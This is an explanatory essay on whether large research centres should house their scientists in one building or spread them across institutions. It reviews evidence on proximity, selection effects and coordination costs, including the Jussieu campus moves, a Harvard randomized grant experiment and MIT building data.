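# Co-location and distributed networks in large research centres

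## The layouts a research centre can have, and why they are hard to compare

In a large research centre, dozens or hundreds of scientists from several specialities share one budget and one mission. Governments and charities set up such centres when a problem, such as designing a better battery or turning plants into fuel, looks too big for any single laboratory. The funder has to decide where the scientists will work. It can put up a building and bring everyone into it, or spend the same money on teams that stay at their own universities.

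Co-location means housing a centre's researchers in one building or on one compact site, so that they can meet without travelling. A distributed centre also has a single budget and mission, but its researchers stay at several institutions. A new building takes years to plan and finish, and some of the people the centre most wants will refuse to move. A distributed centre can start with existing staff and equipment, but its members have to work across distance for as long as the centre lasts. How much this hinders them depends on the kind of distance and on what the centre is trying to produce.

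### Four layouts

The Francis Crick Institute in London is a clear example of a research centre housed in a single building. It opened in 2016 beside St Pancras station, and its biomedical researchers moved there from older laboratories in and around the city.

Some centres have two main sites. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany has campuses in Stuttgart and Tübingen, a short drive apart. Most of its robotics research is in Stuttgart and most of its machine learning research is in Tübingen, so the sites are also divided roughly by subject.

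A hub-and-spokes centre houses many of its researchers at one main site and the rest at partner sites. The Henry Royce Institute, the UK's national institute for advanced materials, has its hub at the University of Manchester and further facilities at partner universities such as Sheffield and Cambridge. The US Department of Energy wanted a similar layout when it asked for each of its energy innovation hubs to have one central location.

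A fully distributed consortium has no main site. Berkeley Lab's *The Way We Work* (2021) describes one such team, which develops Phenix, a software package for working out the structure of molecules. Its members work at six institutions, including Berkeley Lab, Los Alamos National Laboratory, Duke University and Cambridge University, and have collaborated since the early 2000s. The team is smaller than a full-sized centre, and code is easier to share between sites than a half-finished experiment, so the length of the collaboration is weak evidence about how a consortium of chemistry laboratories would fare.

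These labels describe addresses, which are a poor guide to who meets whom. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, reconstructed where laboratories sat on the Jussieu science campus in Paris. Two laboratories there were on average about 170 metres apart, and most funders would call that one site. Yet only about 7% of pairs of laboratories shared a building, and only 6% of the campus's papers had authors from different Jussieu laboratories. Meanwhile, a "distributed" centre may well have forty people on a single corridor at one of its universities.

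### Four kinds of distance

Metres between desks are the most visible distance, but three others often come along with them.

One kind of boundary separates institutions, each with its own rules, pay scales and managers, even when they are across the street from each other. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues) describes the hospitals affiliated with Harvard Medical School, which are separately owned and managed. Four of the five largest are in the same part of Boston, and the fifth is about three miles away, twenty minutes by shuttle bus. In the paper's data, working at the same hospital went with joint grant applications about as strongly as working in the same clinical area did. But people at the same hospital share both an employer and a workplace, so a funder can't tell from this figure which of the two to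 pay for.

Difference in discipline is another kind of distance, and it can separate two people at adjoining desks. Duede, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance*, measured it separately from geography. They used a language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a mathematical space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and took the angle between two points as the intellectual distance. They also asked researchers how much particular papers they cited had shaped their work. Papers from a researcher's own institution had more influence, and their influence grew as their subject differed more from the researcher's. So the effect of geographic distance depends on intellectual distance, and a study that records only kilometres will average together cases where that effect differs.

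Time zones are the easiest to overlook. London and Lagos are about 5,000 kilometres apart but differ by at most an hour, while working hours in London and San Francisco barely overlap. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) compared teams in one city with teams in several cities, and split the second group by whether they crossed a time zone. Teams in several cities produced disruptive work less often than teams in one city, and those that crossed time zones produced it least often.

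A new building closes the physical gap between researchers and, for those who would otherwise live far apart, the gap in hours. It does not by itself close the gap between disciplines. It removes the institutional gap only if the centre also becomes the employer, because researchers still employed by five universities have five sets of rules. A consortium can narrow some of the institutional gap without a building by agreeing on common contracts and data rules.

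### What "co-located" means in the studies

Most of the research relevant to the funder's choice compares co-located people with distributed ones, but the definitions of these two groups vary widely between studies.

Boudreau and colleagues define co-location as being in the same room, while Catalini defines it as being in the same building. Salazar Miranda and Claudel (2021), in *Spatial proximity matters*, also use the same building in their study of researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whom they locate by the office numbers in the staff directory. Lee, Brownstein and colleagues (2010), in *Does Collocation Inform the Impact of Collaboration?*, sorted Harvard's biomedical papers by whether the first and last authors worked in the same building, the same city or different cities. Duede and colleagues first measured distance in kilometres, but saw that the effects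 clustered near zero and switched to five steps: same department, institution, city, country and world.

*Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition* (2025) sorts teams into six levels, from department to international, based on the widest separation between any two members. A team with two authors at one university and a third at another university across town is therefore a city-level team. Lin and colleagues would call the same team "onsite", because they use that term for people in the same city.

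| Scale | "Together" means | "Apart" means | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room | One room for 90 minutes | Another room at the same series of events | Boudreau and colleagues |
| Building | One building | Another building on the same campus | Catalini; Salazar Miranda and Claudel |
| Institution | One university or institute | Another institution, perhaps in the same city | Duede and colleagues |
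| City | Every member in one city | Members in two or more cities | Lin and colleagues |

What a study compares co-location with matters as much as how it defines co-location. No two laboratories in Catalini's data were more than about 450 metres apart, so the results apply to distances within a campus, not to those between cities such as Paris and Lyon. Lin and colleagues define onsite teams by city, so a scientist at the Crick and a collaborator at Imperial College, on the other side of central London, count as an onsite team. If onsite teams do better on that definition, this supports putting a centre in one city, but data on cities cannot show whether it should have one building or six.

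### Integration and breakthrough

Funders want different things from a centre. One is integration, which means combining the knowledge of different specialists into joint results. The alternative is parallel work under one grant, where the chemists publish chemistry, the economists publish economics, and only the centre's name in the acknowledgements connects their papers. The National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025), a review by an expert committee of the US body that advises on science policy, names the degrees in between. In multidisciplinary research, each discipline adds a separate contribution. Interdisciplinary research blends concepts from several disciplines, and transdisciplinary research also integrates their theories and methods.

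A breakthrough is a result that opens a new direction. To count breakthroughs, Lin and colleagues use the disruption index, a citation score from -1 to 1. A work scores high when later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. Two of their examples show how differently a breakthrough and a work of integration can score. The 1953 paper in which James Watson and Francis Crick proposed the structure of DNA scores 0.96, in the top 1% of all papers, while the 2001 paper on the human genome scores -0.017, in the bottom 6%.

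The genome paper came from a consortium of about twenty sequencing centres in six countries, which very successfully merged their data into a single sequence. Its citation score is low because later papers that cite it also tend to cite the earlier work behind it, as one would expect of a project that carried out an existing plan on an enormous scale. The National Academies committee, which was not using a citation score, lists the Human Genome Project among its examples of groundbreaking research. Both judgements are reasonable, but they would lead a funder to opposite conclusions about whether distributed projects make breakthroughs.

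A laboratory in a centre can also make a startling discovery without drawing on anyone else there, and one that it would have made with an ordinary grant. The centre will include the discovery in its annual report even though the layout did not contribute to it. A funder who needs a working product from five specialities should care mostly about integration, and evidence on disruption scores is of secondary use.

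### Selection, and three ways around it

A raw comparison of neighbours with non-neighbours overstates the effect of proximity, because people who already want to work together choose to be near each other. This is called selection. Suppose two chemists plan a paper together, then ask for neighbouring offices, get them, and publish the paper a year later. The comparison would credit the paper to proximity, even though they had planned it before they moved.

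Selection can act on projects as well as on people. Lee and colleagues found that papers were cited more when their first and last authors worked nearer to each other. They suggest that proximity may improve the research, or that investigators may prefer to keep their most promising projects within their own laboratory. Their data fit both explanations, and they say that such observational data cannot establish a cause.

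Random assignment deals with selection most cleanly. Boudreau and colleagues worked with Harvard administrators to redesign a competition for grants in medical imaging. To apply, researchers had to attend one of three evening events, where the organisers randomly assigned about 400 of them to rooms of roughly thirty to forty people to present ideas to one another for 90 minutes. Boudreau and colleagues then compared pairs from the same room with pairs from different rooms. Because the assignment was random, pairs from the same room were no more likely to have already wanted to collaborate than pairs from different rooms. The drawback is that the experiment tested only a brief meeting, and hardly anyone would let a laboratory's location for the next ten years be decided at random.

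A forced move comes closer to that. The Jussieu campus was full of asbestos, and from 1997 a separate public body cleared it building by building, moving laboratories in five waves over 17 years, often at short notice and with little regard for their wishes. The moves put 383 pairs of laboratories into the same building and separated 248 others. Catalini found that before the moves, laboratories in the same building were 2.75 times as likely to collaborate as those in different buildings. During the moves they were only 14% more likely to, and this advantage was not statistically significant. The drop suggests how much of the earlier advantage was due to selection.

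The 14% figure is not a reliable measure of the effect of proximity. When Catalini followed the same pairs over time, sharing a building multiplied their chance of collaborating by 3.5. The raw comparison between laboratories that were together and those that were apart overstated the effect of proximity before the moves and probably understated it afterwards. The moves filled buildings with neighbours who had seldom worked together and so started from a very low rate. Pairs that the moves had split up mostly went on collaborating, which would have raised the rate among laboratories that were apart.

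Following the same pairs is the idea behind a before-and-after comparison, which is possible even without an emergency. Salazar Miranda and Claudel used renovations and new buildings at MIT between 2005 and 2015. Their basic model, for a pair of researchers *p* in year *t*, is

collaboration(*p*, *t*) = β × same building(*p*, *t*) + δ(*p*) + λ(*t*) + ε(*p*, *t*)

Here δ is the pair's own usual rate of writing papers together, λ is whatever made that year good or bad for everyone, and ε is noise. Two old friends who would collaborate from opposite ends of the campus have a high δ, so their friendship no longer inflates β, the effect of sharing a building. But δ does not account for a change that was coming anyway. If administrators moved two groups together because a joint project was about to start, β would include the effect of that project. The study found no sign that collaboration was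 already rising before the move, which is reassuring, but a project that existed only as a plan would not show up in earlier publications.

All three designs follow pairs of people or laboratories, but a funder chooses a layout for a whole centre. Applying the findings to that choice requires some theory of how results for hundreds of pairs combine.

### The science of team science

A young field called the science of team science is partly responsible for supplying that theory. It studies how groups that combine several specialities do research, and it draws on psychology, sociology, communication and the study of organisations. Its researchers ask, among other things, what helps a team combine its members' knowledge.

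The National Academies committee reviewed the field in 2025 and wrote that "the body of literature focused specifically on science teams is limited". Much of the advice given to scientists comes from research on other kinds of teams, in companies, hospitals and the armed forces. The committee judged the support for many recommended practices to be "anecdotal or correlational" and asked for experiments on real science teams. It also listed the proximity of team members among the features that determine whether a practice suits a particular team.

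Studies of science teams are scarce because they need the whole team to take part, preferably for years, and scientists are busy, belong to several teams at once and sometimes distrust surveys and interviews. Funding is also scarce. The National Academies committee notes that funders pay for science teams and for research on teams in general, but seldom for research on science teams.

The National Academies committee cites a pooled analysis in which team debriefs, structured meetings to review what went well and badly, raised performance by about 25%. Later work found that debriefs help both dispersed teams and teams that meet face to face. These findings are borrowed from mostly non-scientific teams, and the largest category in the later work had between 6 and 16 members. A research centre with several hundred staff is closer to what organisational researchers call a multiteam system, a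 set of teams that have their own goals and also share one. The committee warns that such systems are much harder to coordinate, especially when they are geographically dispersed.

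## How being near each other starts collaborations

In the 1970s Thomas Allen, of MIT's Sloan School of Management, compared how often engineers talked to each other about technical matters with how far apart they sat. He found that communication fell steeply with distance, a relationship researchers now call the Allen curve, and reported the result in *Managing the Flow of Technology* (1984; first published 1977). In *Workplace Design, Collaboration, and Discovery*, a review for the National Academies, Jason Owen-Smith reports that a separation of 30 metres was enough to make communication far less likely.

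Allen, Tomlin and Hauptman (2008), in *Combining organisational and physical location to manage knowledge dissemination*, give a formula in which the probability that two engineers communicate regularly is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. By this formula, two people 20 metres apart are a quarter as likely to talk regularly as two people 10 metres apart, and two people 30 metres apart are a ninth as likely.

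Even people who work very close together have a low chance of talking in a given week. A lecture slide from MIT OCW (2006), the university's archive of course materials, plots this chance on a vertical scale that stops at 0.25. Allen and colleagues write that very close neighbours may still not talk, and probably won't unless something else gives them a reason to.

The curve describes where people who talk to each other sit. Managers tend to seat engineers on the same project together, so some of the slope reflects seating decisions rather than the effect of distance. Talking is also very different from running a project together.

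### The steps of a search

Search cost is the time and luck needed to find a collaborator or learn that a joint project is possible. It builds up over several steps and comes before coordination cost, the effort of doing the joint work.

Two people have to meet before they can collaborate, and they mostly meet by accident. Owen-Smith describes a study by Toker and Gray in which scientists at six American university research centres kept diaries for a week. They recorded 1,763 consultations with colleagues. More than 80% were unscheduled and face to face, 8% were planned meetings, and 12% took place by phone or email. Scientists whose colleagues were a longer walk away had fewer unscheduled conversations, but they didn't phone or email significantly more to make up for it.

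People meet while walking around a building as well as at their desks. Kabo and colleagues, whose work Owen-Smith also reviews, traced the shortest route between each scientist's office, laboratory, toilets and lifts in two life science buildings. Scientists whose routes overlapped more were more likely to start collaborating. Owen-Smith finds mixed evidence for the single long corridor that architects sometimes think a building needs. The one at Bell Labs may have worked because managers there deliberately mixed disciplines and expected people to talk.

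After two scientists meet, each has to learn what the other can offer. Boudreau and colleagues list what a scientist would want to know: whether their skills fit together, what the other is currently interested in, what money, equipment and time the other has, and whether the two get on. Very little of this appears on researchers' web pages. The pair then need an idea that neither would have had, or at least pursued, alone, and they have to decide that it deserves time they could spend on something else.

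The economist Robert Solow, whom Catalini quotes, went through these steps without looking for a collaborator. Solow had expected to work in statistics and econometrics, but MIT gave him an office next to Paul Samuelson's. The two talked regularly, and Solow's interests moved towards mainstream economics. This took many conversations, which are hard to arrange with someone in another city whom one has no particular reason to call.

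A joint project needs every step, so the probabilities multiply:

P(project) = P(meet) × P(learn | meet) × P(idea | learn) × P(start | idea)

Each term is the chance of one step given that the previous step has happened. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances for two researchers on one campus are 50%, 20%, 10% and 20%. Multiplied together, these give a 0.2% chance of a project. If moving to the same corridor doubles the first two, the chance of a project quadruples to 0.8%, but the researchers still almost certainly won't have one. The real studies have the same pattern of large relative increases and tiny base rates.

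### A single meeting

The Harvard experiment came close to isolating the first step, meeting in person. Participants differed in whom they had met, but after the event they all received a booklet with everyone's contact details and research posters, and Harvard already had a searchable online directory of its researchers. In each room, half the people stood beside their posters while the other half walked round and asked questions, and then they swapped.

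Applications were due about five weeks later. In the 2017 version of the study, 0.16% of pairs from different rooms applied for a grant together, compared with 0.28% of pairs from the same room, an increase of 75%.

That increase amounts to about eight pairs of people. Out of about 6,700 same-room pairs, 19 applied together, and Boudreau and colleagues calculate that eleven would have done so anyway. They report a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 112%, but in their simplest model the effect is significant only at the 10% level, so a 95% interval should include zero. The experiment is good evidence that a short meeting can start a collaboration, but it doesn't reliably show how often this happens.

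The same-room effect was about a third as large as the difference associated with working in the same hospital, and about 1% as large as that associated with having published together before. Two-thirds of the 224 applications included only one person from the event, so most applicants found their partners elsewhere. Reviewers gave similar scores to applications from same-room pairs and from other pairs. The experiment did not follow the projects through to publication.

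### Years in the same building

At Jussieu the laboratories had years to get to know their new neighbours, and Catalini saw none of the 3.5-fold rise in joint research until at least two years after a move. Where records showed the floor as well as the building, laboratories on the same floor gained roughly twice as much, which fits the steepness of Allen's curve. Collaboration was again rare, with 0.4% of the campus's laboratory pairs writing a paper together in a given year. Sharing a building added about 1.5 percentage points.

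Salazar Miranda and Claudel also found that moving two researchers at MIT into one building raises their collaboration rate. The highest of their several estimates is a gain, in the third year, of 2.7 papers a year for every hundred pairs of researchers. Their introduction describes this as a rise of "up to 2.7", which can be misread as a multiple.

| Comparison | Extra papers per hundred pairs per year |
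|---|---|
| Pairs in one building against pairs in different buildings, no adjustments | 1.77 |
| The same pairs before and after sharing a building | 0.79 |
| The same, also adjusting for earlier joint papers | 0.38 |
| Pairs that moved together against pairs that never shared a building: year of the move | 0.8 |
| The same comparison, third year | 2.7 |
| The same comparison, fifth year | 1.85 |

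The introduction quotes 1.85, but then says that a researcher who gains 100 new colleagues in a building will write 0.8 more papers a year with them, which matches the 0.79 in the second row. Salazar Miranda and Claudel attribute the gap between their two methods to the different weights given to each year's moves. But the model behind the last three rows also does not account for each pair's usual rate of collaboration. Accounting for that rate is the main protection against selection, so 0.79 is the safer figure. It may be too low for the long run, because the average includes the first years after a move, when few new papers have had time to appear.

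The estimated effect for the year two researchers became neighbours probably includes some projects that were already planned. Salazar Miranda and Claudel cite an average delay of about a year between submitting a paper and publishing it, so most joint papers that came out that year must have been under way before the move.

The gain in papers is also larger than the gain in partnerships. In the before-and-after comparison, the share of pairs that wrote anything together in a year rose by only 0.21 percentage points. On those figures, most of the extra papers came from pairs that wrote several. The change in the share of pairs is the more relevant measure for a funder who wants new combinations of people.

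Besides increasing the number of joint papers, closeness could in theory raise or lower their quality. When meeting is easy, two laboratories can try a marginal idea that they would have dropped if they had to cross the campus for each meeting. They can also put more work into a good idea. Catalini therefore expected more weak papers and more strong ones. Among laboratories that did collaborate, those that had moved together were 1.36 times as likely to produce a paper in the most-cited quarter of their field. Papers in the least-cited quarter also increased, but by an amount that could easily be chance, while the number in the second most-cited quarter fell. Failed projects produce no publication, so the data probably exclude some of the weak work.

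### More with the neighbours, less with everyone else

A laboratory with new neighbours has no extra working time, so if it spends some of its week with them, it may spend less with people across the campus or abroad. A study of pairs will record the new contact between neighbours but may miss the decline in more distant work.

Catalini examined all of each laboratory's collaborators during the years when the asbestos work had moved it from its original location. Among the campus affiliations on its papers, the share belonging to other laboratories in the same building rose by 1.6 percentage points, while the share belonging to laboratories elsewhere on campus fell by 3.7 points. Most of that fall was in collaborations with laboratories it had never worked with before, and work inside the laboratory made up the difference. The share of foreign collaborators seems to have fallen too, by about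 2.4 points.

The laboratories published more in those years, so they had not become less productive. Catalini favours the explanation that the emergency gave them worse neighbours than they would have chosen, so they kept to themselves. Some new neighbours may also have been good enough to make outside partners less attractive. This comparison is weaker than the one that tracks pairs, because much else changed for a laboratory during a move.

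A building can make the pairs inside it collaborate much more without increasing collaboration across the whole institution, and that difference matters a lot to a funder. Salazar Miranda and Claudel concede that their method also can't rule this out, since a building that attracts highly collaborative people may do so at the expense of the rest of MIT. A new institute that recruits from several universities could similarly replace old partnerships with new ones, and a count of its internal papers would not show the loss.

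### Similar neighbours or different ones

If closeness works by introducing people, it should help most when they would not otherwise have met. A chemist and an ecologist, for example, may never meet at the conferences where chemists meet each other. Catalini tested this by grouping pairs of laboratories by how much their keywords or cited papers had overlapped before the moves. Sharing a building raised collaboration among the dissimilar pairs, while the estimated gain among the similar pairs was small and not statistically significant. Both estimates are imprecise, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

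The Harvard results show the opposite. Among pairs working in the same clinical area, such as neurology or oncology, the paper's counts imply that about 1.3% of those who had been in the same room applied together, compared with 0.4% of those who had been in different rooms. Among all other pairs, the figure was 0.14% whether or not they had been in the same room. The meeting appears not to have made people from different clinical areas any more likely to apply together. Nor did it particularly help pairs of one imaging specialist and one clinician, even though the grant was meant to combine their knowledge.

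At MIT, too, researchers gained more from sharing a building when they belonged to the same broad field. But the study used only eleven fields, one of which covered all of engineering, so two people in the same field could easily be strangers. There was also some evidence that collaboration rose more in buildings with four to seven departments than in those with one to three.

Whether people already know each other's work may matter more than whether they share a subject, which is only a rough guide to it. On a university campus, departments usually sit together, and laboratories in one specialty have often met already. Harvard's hospitals are separate organisations, so two neurologists there may well not have met. The Harvard applicants also had only five weeks to write an application, while the dissimilar laboratories at Jussieu had years, and people with the same training can turn a conversation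 into a proposal more quickly. None of the studies tested this explanation directly, but it would account for most of the disagreement between them.

Duede and colleagues studied whether one scientist's work changes another's, which happens earlier than a joint paper. They surveyed authors in 15 fields, who rated the influence of about 12,000 works they had cited from 1 (very minor) to 5 (motivated the whole project). Works from a different department at the author's own institution had the most influence. Works from the author's own department had less, perhaps because close colleagues know too many of the same things to surprise each other.

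A work also had more influence on authors who knew its writer, had heard it presented, or had received it from a colleague than on authors who had found it in a database. This fits the idea that closeness helps people learn what others know. But the meetings were not necessarily accidental, since some of the most influential works came from supervisors and previous collaborators.

Their main model can be written as a multiplier on the odds of a higher influence rating when the cited work comes from the same institution:

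multiplier = exp(2.16 − 1.13 × *s*)

Here *s* is the similarity between the two papers, where 1 means that they point in the same direction in the mathematical space of subjects and 0 means that they are unrelated. The multiplier falls from 8.6 at *s* = 0, the figure that Duede and colleagues emphasise, to 2.8 at *s* = 1. Scientists seldom cite completely unrelated papers, so the multiplier for a typical citation will be closer to 2.8.

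A more awkward problem is that the survey covers only works that people cited. Scientists may routinely cite strangers' papers on their own subject, but they will probably cite a colleague's paper on a distant subject only if it influenced their work. That alone could make such papers look unusually influential. Response rates were also low, from about 13% in oncology to 34% in the history and philosophy of science.

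*The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) infers from the survey that European "centres of excellence", which gather scholars from one discipline or a few related ones, encourage the most routine connections and leave out the most surprising ones. It has no data on outcomes from any such centre. If the inference is right, a funder who pays for a building and fills it with one specialty gets less value from proximity than one who brings together less related fields.

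### What lasts after people move apart

The separations at Jussieu are the most useful part of Catalini's study for choosing a layout. If closeness mainly helps researchers find collaborators, putting laboratories together should start collaborations, and moving them apart later should do little harm because the researchers have already found each other. If closeness mainly makes it easier for them to work together, moving the laboratories apart should undo the effect of putting them together.

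Catalini found that collaboration clearly rose after laboratories moved close together and did not fall significantly after they separated. This suggests that people may need time together to start a collaboration but not to keep one going. If so, a centre could bring its researchers together for a limited period and have them continue their new collaborations after they return home.

I would not rely too heavily on this result, and neither should a funder, because finding no significant fall does not show that there was no fall. One of Catalini's models estimates that the number of joint papers dropped by about a third after separation, with a margin of error running from a drop of two-thirds to a rise of nearly a fifth. Another model, which counts whether a pair published together at all, puts the change slightly above zero. The separated laboratories also tended to work on related subjects,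 so they had other occasions to meet, such as teaching and conferences. They had only moved across a campus, so old partners were still a few minutes' walk away.

After laboratories had been neighbours for five years or more, the references in their papers were 20% more similar, excluding papers they had written together. When laboratories were separated, their research became less similar again. Existing partnerships could survive the move, but the partners picked up each other's new ideas less easily and produced fewer papers in the most-cited quarter.

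The evidence for longer distances is less direct. Clancy's essay on innovation research, *Proximity*, collects several studies of ties that outlast a move. Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale found that when inventors move to another city, inventors in the old city keep citing their new patents unusually often. About 80% of the extra citations come from former co-inventors or people at their former employer. Head, Li and Minondo found that mathematicians are less likely to cite each other the farther apart they live, but in data from the early 2000s onwards this effect disappears once one accounts for personal ties, such as having worked in the same department. Freeman, Ganguli and Murciano-Goroff found that most co-authors in three scientific fields first met when they were near each other.

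These results are consistent with the Jussieu finding that people can stay acquainted after they stop working near each other. But they are better evidence about keeping up with someone's work than about working together, because a citation takes a few seconds and a joint experiment can take years.

It is also unclear how long people need to spend together. Ninety minutes was enough to lead to a few grant applications at Harvard, but joint papers at Jussieu took at least two years to appear. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers also leave every few years, so a centre that brings everyone together once will have to do it again or accept that its newer members know only the people at their own site.

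### From a campus to a centre

Jussieu, MIT and Harvard's hospitals are collections of largely independent research groups. Nobody had told laboratories on the same corridor at Jussieu to work together, and most pairs never did. In a research centre, by contrast, the director may have chosen the partners and written their joint projects into the grant application before anyone moves in. Those pairs have already done much of the work of finding each other, so sharing a building matters less for them, at least at the start.

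A shared mission could also make being near each other more productive. Allen and colleagues found that neighbours rarely communicate without a reason, and a centre gives them one. A battery chemist who overhears a modeller complaining about missing electrolyte data is more likely to offer help if both have to deliver the same battery. The centre's proposal cannot have listed every useful partnership, particularly for a project lasting five or ten years, so researchers should still have some to discover.

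A funder cannot tell from the campus studies which of these effects is larger. The studies counted papers or grant applications when people who were free to ignore each other became neighbours. If a centre's chemists and engineers have already agreed to build something, the centre depends more on their ability to finish the project than on bringing them into contact.

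## What distance costs a project that is already running

Suppose a battery chemist changes an electrolyte recipe on a Tuesday. A modeller down the corridor will probably know by Thursday. A modeller in another city may not find out until the next monthly call, after simulating the old recipe for three weeks. Distance adds to their coordination costs but not their search costs, since they agreed to work together long ago. Coordination costs include redoing the simulations, as well as the calls and written updates that would have prevented the mistake.

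### Twelve investigators, 66 pairs

The layout of a team determines how many pairs of colleagues have to work across a distance. Twelve investigators form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. With six people at each of two sites, every site has 15 pairs of its own, which leaves 36 cross-site pairs. With three people at each of four sites, every site has only 3 pairs, which leaves 54. For any layout,

cross-site pairs = (*N*² − Σ*n*ᵢ²) / 2

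where *N* is the size of the whole team and *n*ᵢ is the number of people at site *i*.

| Layout | Same-site pairs | Cross-site pairs | Hours a week | Pairs of institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site of twelve | 66 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| One site of nine, three sites of one | 36 | 30 | 16 | 6 |
| Two sites of six | 30 | 36 | 17 | 1 |
| Four sites of three | 12 | 54 | 20 | 6 |

The hours are illustrative and based on two people needing ten minutes a week to keep up with each other if they work at the same site, and twenty if they work at different sites. In the last column, each site is assumed to belong to a different institution.

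By this count, going from one site to two adds six hours, while going from two to four adds only three more. For contracts, the second expansion adds more than the first, because two institutions need one agreement, while four that each sign with all the others need six.

Real teams don't need all 66 pairs to talk every week, and a sensible leader will try to keep the people who need to talk at the same site. The count also leaves out the way people form camps. The National Research Council's *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015), the predecessor of the National Academies' 2025 review, describes research in which conflict was highest and trust lowest in teams with two co-located subgroups, such as half the members in one country and half in another. Two sites of six may therefore be more trouble than their 36 cross-site pairs suggest. When a hub has small partner sites, the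 hub's habits tend to dominate, and people at the other sites may have less status and find that nobody notices what they need.

### Corrections, vocabulary and silence

*Distance Matters* (Olson and Olson, 2000) draws on more than ten years of field and laboratory studies of people working together and apart. Some of the groups studied were software teams that shared a single project room. Team members joined conversations because they overheard them, or helped a colleague because they could see how long that colleague had been stuck. At one company, six such teams produced twice as much software per hour of staff time as the company's average. These teams had also learned a new development method and had no other projects, so the shared room was not the only difference.

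In the laboratory, groups of three people who already knew each other had an hour and a half to design an automatic post office. Groups with only an audio link and a shared editor produced worse designs than groups in one room. Groups with high-quality video did as well as groups in one room, but spent more of their time clarifying what they meant and deciding how to proceed. Distance can therefore take up working time without lowering the quality of the result, and measuring only results will not show this.

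Some of those hours go to sorting out vocabulary. To a chemist, "yield" is the share of the possible product that a reaction gives, while to a crop scientist it is tonnes per hectare. Two people at the same bench will notice the difference within minutes, because one of them will look puzzled, but over email they may not notice it until the numbers fail to add up.

Cramton (2001), in *The Mutual Knowledge Problem and Its Consequences for Dispersed Collaboration*, studied thirteen dispersed teams and sorted their misunderstandings into five kinds. Members failed to pass on or remember facts about each other's circumstances. Some information reached only part of the team, and some reached members at different speeds. Members also had trouble telling which part of a message mattered most to its sender, and they misread silence. An unanswered email can mean that the recipient agrees, disagrees,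 is on holiday or never got it, and a colleague in the next office can find out which by walking over.

Cramton argues that people who can't see their partners' circumstances tend to blame the partners themselves. She draws on experiments by the communication theorist Rolv Blakar and colleagues, who gave pairs of family members maps of a city and asked one to describe a marked route to the other. The participants weren't told that their maps differed. Some pairs began to question the maps. In others, people blamed their own explanations or their partner's, and one person complained, "You give damned bad explanations!" A dispersed team that blames people in this way loses goodwill as well as time, and it doesn't find the differences in information that caused the problem.

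People could prevent much of this by describing their circumstances, but groups mostly discuss what many of their members already know. If each person who knows a fact has a 20% chance of mentioning it in a meeting, a fact that six people know will come up 74% of the time (1 − 0.8⁶), and a fact that one person knows only 20% of the time. Everyone at one site may know about a broken freezer or a week of exams that nobody at the other sites has heard of, but often only one person from that site is on the call.

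Thirteen teams are enough to identify kinds of failure but not to show how common they are in science. The National Research Council reviews a larger study, by Cummings, Espinosa and Pickering, of 120 complex software and hardware projects. They found that working across cities and working across time zones were each associated with coordination delay, by which they meant slow replies, frequent requests for clarification and rework.

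### Calendars, contracts and careers

Some obstacles would remain even if the partners were across the street from each other. One university teaches in semesters and another in quarters, so their staff are free in different weeks. Ethics boards read the rules on human subjects differently, and universities disagree about who owns an invention. Cummings and Kiesler (2011), in *Organization Theory and New Ways of Working in Science*, report an interview with a researcher whose project needed to move equipment from one member university to another. Accounting rules and legal barriers made this impossible.

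INSciTS's *Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams*, a set of slides from a network of team science researchers, lists further differences between institutions, including how they pay doctoral students, how they treat author order and whether they promote people for interdisciplinary work. Promotion rules probably do the most harm when nobody mentions them. If a department promotes junior staff for first-author papers in its own discipline, a junior member will sensibly finish those papers before cleaning the dataset that four other universities are waiting for, and her partners there will see only that the data are late.

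### Projects with more universities

The best-known attempt to measure how distance hinders scientific projects began with 62 projects that a US National Science Foundation (NSF) programme supported in 1998 and 1999. Cummings and Kiesler (2003), in *Coordination and Success in Multidisciplinary Scientific Collaborations*, compared the projects by how many disciplines and how many universities their principal investigators came from. Projects with more universities were significantly less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes. Projects with more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as the others and did not appear to lose more through poor coordination.

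The study was exploratory and had a small sample. The investigators also reported their own outcomes, and people may remember a disappointing project as badly coordinated.

*Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007) examined how investigators on 491 NSF projects coordinated their work and whether the projects produced new knowledge, created tools and trained students. Dividing responsibility for tasks and transferring knowledge among the investigators stood out as predictors of success. Projects with more universities did less to coordinate and had fewer of these outcomes.

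To see whether the first fact accounted for the second, they used mediation analysis, which separates the part of an association that runs through an intermediate factor from the part that doesn't. In its simplest form it has two equations:

coordination = *a* × universities + other factors

outcomes = *b* × coordination + *c* × universities + other factors

The product *a* × *b* is the part of the penalty explained by coordination, and *c* is the rest. Cummings and Kiesler concluded that insufficient coordination explained the negative relationship between the number of universities and the outcomes. If so, a project at five universities could do as well as a project at one, provided its members coordinated as much.

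This result is encouraging for a distributed centre, but it is weaker than it sounds. The equations assume that coordination affects outcomes, but outcomes may also affect coordination, since a project with nothing to report has little reason to meet. Half-hearted partners would also coordinate less and produce less wherever they worked. Even if the equations are right, the members of a five-university project would have to spend more hours to reach the same level of coordination, as the video groups did in Olson and Olson's laboratory. A tally of outcomes leaves out those hours and may also miss a fall in quality. At Jussieu, laboratories that had moved apart mostly kept publishing together, but they produced fewer papers in the most-cited quarter of their field.

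With other colleagues, Cummings and Kiesler later followed 549 research groups in *Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size* (2013). This time they used publications and citations, which don't depend on anyone's memory, and compared each group's record before its project started with its record five to nine years later. Larger groups produced more than smaller ones, but each additional member added less when the group was more mixed. One can write the relationship as

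gain from one more member = *b* − *d* × *H*

where *H* is the group's heterogeneity, measured by disciplines or by institutions, and *b* and *d* are positive. Mixing disciplines reduced the gain from size, just as mixing institutions did.

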